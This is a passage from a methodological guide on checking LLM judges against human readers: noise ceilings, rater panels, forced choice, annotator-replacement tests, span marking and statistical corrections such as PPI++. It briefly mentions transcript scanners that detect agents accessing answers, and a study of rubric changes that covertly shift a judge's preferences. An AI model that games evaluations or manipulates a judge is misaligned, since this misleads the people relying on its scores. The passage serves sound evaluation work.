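| Readers' ratings | Random distance | Readers' distance | Weight | Judge's rating | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
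| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | 0 | any | not counted |

The readers' scores for the last text differ more than random scores would, so its weight is set to zero. The judge's score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60.

The weights make this mostly a measure of easy cases. For the content of Java summaries, the unanimous half of the items carries 88 percent of the weight and the most contested items carry almost none. A judge could therefore change all its verdicts on contested texts and keep nearly the same score. A judge can also score above 1 by always giving a middling rating, which can be closer to each reader's rating than the readers' ratings are to one another. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, but GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 0.99 with a wide margin of error, so the negotiation between agents may have added little. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored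 between 0.85 and 0.88, slightly above Mistral Large's 0.82, although their alphas were lower.

### The highest correlation that noisy ratings allow

A held-out reader shows how closely one person matches the other readers. Even a perfect judge could not match their ratings exactly, because those ratings include random variation. The closest match that any judge could achieve is called the noise ceiling.

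Suppose each text has a true score, which is the average that an unlimited number of similar readers would give it. The perfect judge always returns that score. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives its correlation with the average of k readers as:

ceiling = √(V / (V + N / k))

V is the variance of the true scores across texts, and N is the average variance of individual ratings around those scores. If V is 1 and N is 2, the ceiling with three readers is √(1 / 1.67), or 0.77, and the ceiling with 12 readers is 0.93. With three readers, one reader would correlate only about 0.41 with the average of the other two. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would then predict the group's opinion better than a single reader, but would still be well below the ceiling.

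*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the ceiling when texts have different numbers of ratings and some are more disputed than others. The method computes the variance of the average ratings directly from the data, then subtracts the part due to disagreement among readers to estimate V. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the averages of two similar groups of readers. Cumlin checked this on four datasets of speech, film and music by splitting the raters in half, and the two figures differed by at most 0.04. Because both halves came from the same pool, this check can't detect a bias that all the raters share. The ceiling will also be too high if raters influence one another.

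A ceiling helps explain a poor result. In Cumlin's example, a program that predicts the quality of recorded speech had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. The listeners were less consistent about those clips, but the program was also much further below the ceiling, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the low correlation.

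### Judges of legal reasoning and law students

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, conclude that LLM judges of legal reasoning are "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". They had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared the analyses with the Court's own. The students and LLM judges rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly each GPT-5.4 analysis covered four steps: whether the state had interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary.

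The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. The judges' scores correlated with the students' average at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. Raina and colleagues take this to mean that the judges consistently follow a pattern that models share but people don't.

But an alpha of 0.09 means that the students' average is a very noisy target. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of three:

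reliability of the average = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

The highest correlation we could expect from a perfect judge is the square root of this, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is more than two-thirds of that maximum, and Claude's 0.16 is a third.

The judges' ratings are noisy too. If each judge had a reliability of 0.41 and measured the same quality as the students, the expected correlation would be √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31. The three observed correlations average 0.24, and each would have a standard error of roughly 0.13 with 60 analyses. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether the judges and the students were rating different things or the same thing with a lot of noise.

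The ceiling of 0.48 is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because alpha falls if one student is consistently stricter than the others, even though the students' average would still rank the analyses well. The ceiling would also be higher if the averages combined the four steps of each analysis. With an alpha of 0.15 instead of 0.09, it would be 0.59, and with an alpha of 0.05, it would be 0.37.

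Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to most ratings being near the top of the scale, and note that the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. But two people who rated at random, without reading the analyses, would be within one point of each other 90 percent of the time if each gave 5s half the time, 4s 40 percent of the time and 3s 10 percent of the time. The clustering may well explain the low alpha, but it doesn't make the students' average any more informative about which analysis is better.

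Averages over many analyses give better evidence on both sides, because random errors partly cancel. On average, the judges rated the step on legitimate aims lowest for two of the three prompts, while the students rated the step on necessity lowest for all three. Necessity is the hardest step because the Court has to weigh free expression against other interests. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, for example, the Court accepted that checking many loose pages would overburden the staff, which GPT-5.4 missed. If the judges systematically overlook gaps like this, they are measuring something different from the students.

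However, all three judges and all three students ranked the prompts in the same order. The prompt that set out the four steps produced the most thorough analyses, and the one without guidance produced the least thorough. So "reliable but not valid" may be too harsh a verdict on the judges' comparison of prompts and too mild on their scores for the step on necessity. If a dozen students rated the same analyses, the ceiling would rise to about 0.74, and a judge that stayed at 0.33 would be much harder to defend. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* also concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are not enough.

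### Experts and crowdworkers

More raters won't help if they are the wrong people for the question. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan compared each panel's ratings with one set of scores from a single judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows ranges across the four qualities.

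| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with the panel's average | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| One reader's correlation with the rest of the panel | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.85–0.98 | 0.91 |
| Variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 18–34% | about 1% |
| Variation explained by which article it summarizes | 5–23% | 11–16% |

This judge would seem decent if checked only against the expert ratings and useless if checked only against the crowd ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another and their ceiling is above 0.9, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07, so a weak judge doesn't explain it either. Across six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from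 0.13 to 0.55, while the average correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Narayanan then checked what each panel's ratings depended on. If a panel can tell good summarization systems from bad ones, knowing which system wrote a summary should help predict its rating. This was true for the experts. For the crowd, the system explained about 1 percent of the variation in ratings, which is what random labels would give. The article explained 11 to 16 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Ratings like the crowd's can't be used in a benchmark for ranking systems, because they depended slightly on the article and not detectably on the system.

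This check doesn't prove the experts right, because it assumes that the systems really differ and that the ratings are meant to rank them. A worthless score can also pass it. The system that wrote a summary explains 34 percent of the variation in length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with an average of about 27 percent for the experts' ratings, so a program that only counted words would do better on this check than the experts.

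The experts' agreement also came partly from rating the summaries twice and being able to see one another's first scores the second time. Their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers had the same instructions but rated once, anonymously, and their alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round. The crowdworkers were also screened native speakers of English, and Narayanan warns against taking the result as evidence that they did poor work.

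It is more puzzling what the crowdworkers agreed about. More than 80 percent of the variation in their average ratings was consistent across crowdworkers, but the system and the article together explain at most 17 percent. About two-thirds of the variation must therefore depend on something about the particular summary that the experts' ratings do not reflect. Narayanan rules out length, and also a general impression of quality that affected all four ratings, because the crowd's overall ratings hardly correlated with the experts' either.

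A mistake in the data could produce the same pattern. If somebody had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still depend a little on the article, but the ratings would be unrelated to the system, the length or the experts' opinion. Narayanan confirmed that the copy of the data reproduces published agreement figures, but this check couldn't detect such a mix-up because each summary's five ratings would have moved together. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Reading 20 summaries that the crowd rated high and the experts low should show whether the crowdworkers were responding to something in the text.

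Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found that only SummEval allows this comparison, because it has separate ratings of the same texts by two identifiable panels and covers several systems. Most of the others merge the ratings, don't identify the raters or cover only one system. Anyone commissioning new ratings can avoid the first two problems by recording which panel each rating came from and publishing the individual ratings along with the average.

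### Texts with more than one acceptable rating

Readers can also give different ratings when they don't disagree. Suppose ten readers have to say whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and they split five to five. This could happen either because five are sure that it is toxic and five are sure that it isn't, or because all ten think either answer is reasonable and picked one because the form required it.

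Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this usual format, called forced choice, with one in which readers mark every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, and leaving aside careless mistakes, the two are related as follows:

share choosing yes = share accepting only yes + (share accepting both × chance of picking yes when both seem reasonable)

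In the example, this is 0.5 + (0 × any chance) = 0.5 for the readers who are sure and 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.5 for those who find both answers reasonable. Since the forced choices provide only the total, nobody can tell from them what the readers considered acceptable. Under the other format, half of the sure readers and all of the undecided ones would mark "toxic" as reasonable.

The difference matters for judges because they may settle such cases differently from people. Suppose a judge and all the readers would accept either answer for a comment. If the readers usually pick "not toxic" when forced to choose and the judge picks "toxic", forced choice records a disagreement even though the judge and the readers accept the same answers. Forced choice can also hide a disagreement, when a judge and a reader pick the same answer but only one of them would also accept the other answer.

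Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models as judges. The models differed in how they settled such cases. Of the texts a model rated as not fluent when forced to choose, it would also have accepted "fluent" for about 10 to 53 percent, depending on the model. In one comparison on fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on a common measure of agreement with forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many texts were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

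The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted, trying a range of assumptions based on the models' behaviour. The experiments show how badly the choice of a judge can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Their method also assumes that all readers pick between acceptable answers in the same way, whereas one reader may always choose the answer more favourable to the text and another may never do so.

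Their simplest advice is to add a "maybe" option with an explicit, fixed meaning, such as "both yes and no are reasonable". Otherwise, readers might use "maybe" when they are unsure or haven't read closely. If adding a "maybe" option isn't possible, readers can mark all acceptable answers. If forced choices already exist, it may be enough to have readers answer about 100 items in both formats and use those answers to estimate what the remaining choices mean. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having full answers for every item.

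The extra question adds very little work to a case review. Han's two readers of the answers about a women-only space gave opposite verdicts with high confidence. If each had also been asked whether the other verdict was reasonable, we would know whether they disagreed about the case or only about which of two acceptable verdicts to give.

### When a judge can replace a reader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test of whether a judge can replace human raters. The test holds out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person does. It requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large projects.

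*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, which lowers alpha to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

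Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not in every combination. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35 percent). Using the best of several prompts for each judge raises this to 95 cases (47 percent), but trying several prompts also gives each judge more chances to pass by luck. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among the human raters is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement for the judge to preserve. That would exclude the law students' ratings, whose alpha was 0.09. The same caution applies to Han's 14 cases with plain verdicts, where Cohen's kappa was 0.14.

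A judge can also pass the test while consistently disagreeing with a minority of readers. Suppose eight of ten readers see no blame in a set of answers and two see a lot of it, perhaps because they have been in the situation described. A judge that agrees with the eight will usually raise the panel's agreement when it replaces a randomly chosen reader. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of readers if the judge is supposed to represent every group. Two readers are too few for this, because the test needs at least three ratings per item, so the reviewer would first have to recruit more readers like them.

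## Changing the score and reporting what the review supports

After a review, the reviewer has to decide what to do with the score. The politeness score in the opening example can stay unchanged if people stop using it to measure equal treatment. Other findings are reasons to replace the score or stop using it.

| What the review found | What to do |
|---|---|
| The score matches the readers on something narrower than its name suggests | Keep it and narrow the claim |
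| Readers disagree about the overall verdict but agree on its parts | Split the score |
| The pattern appears only when several texts are read together | Change the unit |
| Particular passages decide the readers' verdicts | Mark passages instead of rating whole texts |
| The score's errors cluster in cases that can be recognised in advance | Send those cases to people |
| Readers disagree even about the parts, or no version of the score follows them | Drop the number |

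Narrowing the claim takes the least work, because nobody has to rescore anything. A chart labelled "fairness" is relabelled "difference in politeness". The auditor's question about blame is still unanswered, but the label no longer suggests that the chart settles it.

Splitting the score would have suited the texts on climate and school closures, where students agreed more about separate aspects than about the overall stance. A stance score could be split into separate scores for causes, responsibility, benefit of the doubt and the treatment of complaints. Averaging the four afterwards would undo the gain, because the choice of weights would then determine what the readers disagree about.

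To address convergence and withdrawal, the judge could score a larger unit, reading both answers in a pair and recording whether each takes a position. This would reduce the sample size. Han's 288 prompts belong to only 32 families, so a pattern found in half of the families would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Sending selected cases to people works only if the reviewer can predict where the score will fail. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compares a judge's past scores with an expert's and counts a score as good if the two are close enough. It then trains a model to predict whether the judge's score for each new text will be good. Each judge, task and quality being scored needs its own predictor, and therefore its own expert ratings. A reviewer could give people the texts with the scores predicted least likely to be good, plus a random sample of the rest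 to estimate how many errors remain there.

A report can drop the score and still present the cases and the readers' descriptions, which are informative without it. Han gives no final score for stance and argues that a proper benchmark would need clearer standards for when a difference counts as bias, when the situation justifies it and when it depends on the reader. It is best to decide whether to drop a score before seeing which model it favours, because otherwise an inconvenient score will look more flawed than a flattering one.

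### Marking errors in the text

A rating of 3 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't show which sentence is wrong. In span annotation, an annotator marks each faulty passage and labels the type of fault.

The method has a long history in expert assessment of translations. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme from 2014, annotators mark each error and record its category and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag and colleagues, 2021) reports a large-scale study in which professional translators applied the scheme. Their ranking of translation systems differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' overall ratings. Most major errors carried a penalty of five points and most minor ones a penalty of one. The total is again a single number, but anyone who doubts it can look up the errors used to calculate it.

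Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, tested whether language models can do the marking. Six models received written guidelines, and for each fault they returned the exact words, a category and a short reason. The texts were of three kinds:

- 1,200 weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports that models had written from data, with six categories of error and marks by selected crowdworkers
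- 2,854 translations from English, with major and minor errors marked by professional translators
- 100 news articles, with 18 propaganda techniques marked by experts

The main measure was an F1 score for overlapping characters, which gives partial credit for partial overlap and requires the same category. On the texts written from data, pairs of people scored only 0.13, and every model agreed with people better than that. On translations, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.22, compared with 0.25 between people. On propaganda, all six models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

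To see whether such low figures meant that most of the marks were wrong, Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' marks by hand and judged 49.5 percent of them fully correct. The crowdworkers did no better, with 45.3 percent correct among 108 human marks on the texts written from data. The models' correct marks overlapped with human marks of the same category by only 24 percent. People and models often found different real faults or labeled the same fault differently, and an overlap score counts both cases as errors.

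Marking a thousand texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. Reviewers should treat marks of this quality as leads to check. In a smaller trial, removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.16 to 0.09.

Span annotation doesn't suit every fault. Kasner and colleagues exclude omissions and overall style, because neither has a passage to mark. In the opening example, an annotator could mark "try making your points shorter" in the second answer, but the inequality also depends on the first answer having no such advice. The annotator would have to mark who is blamed in each answer and then compare the marks.

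Asking readers to mark the words behind their labels also doesn't settle a disagreement about where a category's boundary lies, because readers can highlight many of the same words and still choose different labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive, for which annotators had highlighted the words behind their labels. In 58.2 percent of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both.

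### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the score is still used as a yes-or-no flag after the review, the next step is often to estimate how many texts have the fault. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that does this using the share of texts flagged and the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a judge flags 25 percent of a collection and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, the figures Mohl and colleagues report for the GPT-5.4 scanner that looked for access to the answer. The estimated share of flawed texts is (0.25 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1), or about 17 percent. In a collection of 1,000 texts, the judge would flag about 117 of the 167 flawed texts and 133 of the 833 sound ones, 250 in all.

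The 17 percent estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent intervals are 0.58 to 0.84 for the scanner's sensitivity and 0.82 to 0.86 for its specificity. Across these intervals, the estimate could range from 11 to 25 percent, and that range leaves out sampling error in the flagged share.

Error rates measured on other texts may also be wrong for the new ones. The same scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, the security benchmark, probably because its tasks require agents to look for information they aren't supposed to have. If the specificity on a new collection were 0.75 instead of 0.84, a judge would flag 25 percent of the texts even if none had the fault.

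If the judge had flagged only 12 percent of the texts, the formula would give an impossible result of −7 percent, because a specificity of 0.84 implies false alarms on 16 percent of sound texts. Such a result is a useful warning that either the error rates don't fit the collection or the sample was unrepresentative by chance, and rounding it up to zero would hide the problem.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, J is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

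Even when a judge is fairly accurate, correcting its scores may not be worthwhile. Someone with 200 human labels can use them to measure and correct for the judge's errors, or can estimate the rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out which estimate is more precise when the judge can score an unlimited number of texts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise at any true rate. At 0.90, it is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

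### Combining many scores with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine automated scores with human labels. An automated judge scores every text, people label a random sample, and the difference between the judge's scores and the human labels in that sample is used to correct the judge's overall rate.

Suppose the judge flags 25 percent of a large collection. In a random sample of 200 texts, it flags 28 percent, and people find the fault in 19 percent. The judge overstates the rate by nine points in the sample, so the estimate for the collection is 25 − 9, or 16 percent. This is lower than the 19 percent that people found in the sample because the sample had a larger share of flagged texts than the whole collection.

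A poor judge shouldn't have that much influence. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's effect, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The analyst estimates the best λ from the labelled sample. For a judge like the scanner, the best λ would be about 0.4, which gives an estimate of about 18 percent.

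*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the correction from error rates. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The table uses the paper's formulas to give 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for 200 random human labels, a true rate of one in six and an unlimited number of automated scores.

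| Method | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.84 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |
| Correction from error rates | ±9.8 | ±3.8 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 | ±3.3 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.6 | ±3.1 |

With the weaker judge, two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the judge. The third method, PPI++, does slightly better, and its gain is equivalent to adding about 55 human labels. With the stronger judge, the gain is equivalent to adding more than 350.

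These advantages depend on labelling a random sample from the collection. If the reviewer instead labelled a set in which half the texts had the fault, a judge with the scanner's error rates would flag 43 percent of that set, seven points too few. Adding seven points to the 25 percent for the collection would give 32 percent, almost twice the true figure. The correction from error rates would still give 17 percent, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. When that assumption holds, it suits human labels collected elsewhere, while PPI++ is the better choice for a fresh random sample.

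The cases in a targeted review suit neither method, since the reviewer often picked them because the score seemed wrong. Choosing each new text based on earlier verdicts also breaks the usual assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer versions allow adaptive choices.

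### Comparing two models

Errors in a judge matter more when comparing models, because the judge may treat their answers differently. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the result each method produced from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

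| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison much worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the narrow interval around that result did not reflect the error. PPI++ put the right model ahead but tripled its lead.

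Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that doing so is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

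Statistical correction cannot fix a score that measures the wrong property. If people label blame while the judge scores politeness, PPI++ can still give a valid estimate of the rate of blame, but the best weight on the judge's scores will be near zero, and nearly all the information will come from the human labels. The judge's scores for individual answers will be no more informative about blame than before.

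### Testing a revised rubric on fresh cases

Like a revised definition for human readers, a revised rubric needs testing on cases that weren't used to revise it. A new line about blame may work only on the cases that prompted it, and it may cause errors on texts that were scored correctly under the old rubric.

The simplest plan is to set aside some cases at random before the first reading. Once the new rubric is final, the reviewer runs both the old and new versions on those unread cases.

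To find out which version of a rubric is better, people need to read only the texts on which the two disagree. Suppose the old and new rubrics give the same yes-or-no label to 270 of 300 fresh texts. Readers who don't know which rubric gave which label read the other 30, and agree with the new one on 21 and the old one on 9. The new rubric is right on 12 more texts, a gain of four percentage points in accuracy. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The readings don't show how accurate either rubric is overall, because both could be wrong on many of the other 270.

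The fresh cases should also cover every kind of text the judge will grade. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that changes to a rubric can pass benchmark checks and still shift a judge's preferences in another domain. A rubric for workplace advice therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to medical advice. If the reviewer revises the rubric again after seeing the results, the test cases are no longer fresh.

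### What to put in the report

A report should include the unresolved cases. Suppose two people read 200 random texts. They agree that 20 have a fault and 150 don't, and they disagree about 30. Leaving out the 30 gives a fault rate of 12 percent, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 10 to 25 percent, depending on how those 30 are resolved. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility and blame, kept only questions with matching human judgments and warns that this may favour clearer and less contentious items. A judge will probably look better on such a set than on everything people ask.

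Each rate in the report should be marked as raw or corrected. For a corrected rate, Fiedler's checklist also includes the method, the number of human labels, the models whose outputs people labeled, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

The example below is a filled-in report for Han's 20 cases. The agreement figures and the stricter count were recalculated from Han's published record, and the last three rows are conclusions from the evidence, not Han's own wording.

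| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Difference in stance: whom each answer blames, excuses or takes seriously. Whether anything justifies the difference is a separate question. |
| Unit | A pair of answers, or several pairs together where the pattern requires it |
| Readouts | An older single score, a feature rubric and a direct comparison of each pair. The case record does not include their scores. |
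| Selection | 20 cases from ten prompt families, picked for what they could show. They are not a random sample. |
| Readers | Two people. The second did not see the first one's verdicts. |
| Counts by class | 8 anchor cases, 6 boundary disagreements and 6 score-object mismatches. If a mismatch requires that the readers were at least partly describing the same pattern, the counts are 8, 7 and 5. |
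| Agreement | The same verdict on 8 of the 14 cases with two plain yes-or-no answers. Kappa is 0.14, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 0.7. |
| Unresolved cases | 2, 8, 10, 16, 17 and 19, on which the readers disagree, and 3, on which they answered different questions |
| Claims allowed | Polite answers can differ in stance in a way that two people notice independently, as in case 1. A score for the difference between two answers can miss that both take the same side, as in case 9. |
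| Claims not allowed | That a certain share of the model's answers differ in stance, that people generally agree about stance, that the model is biased, or that one readout is more accurate than another |
| Decision | Use the readouts to find cases for people to read. Record whether each answer takes a position. Publish no overall stance score until a revised version has passed a test on fresh cases. |
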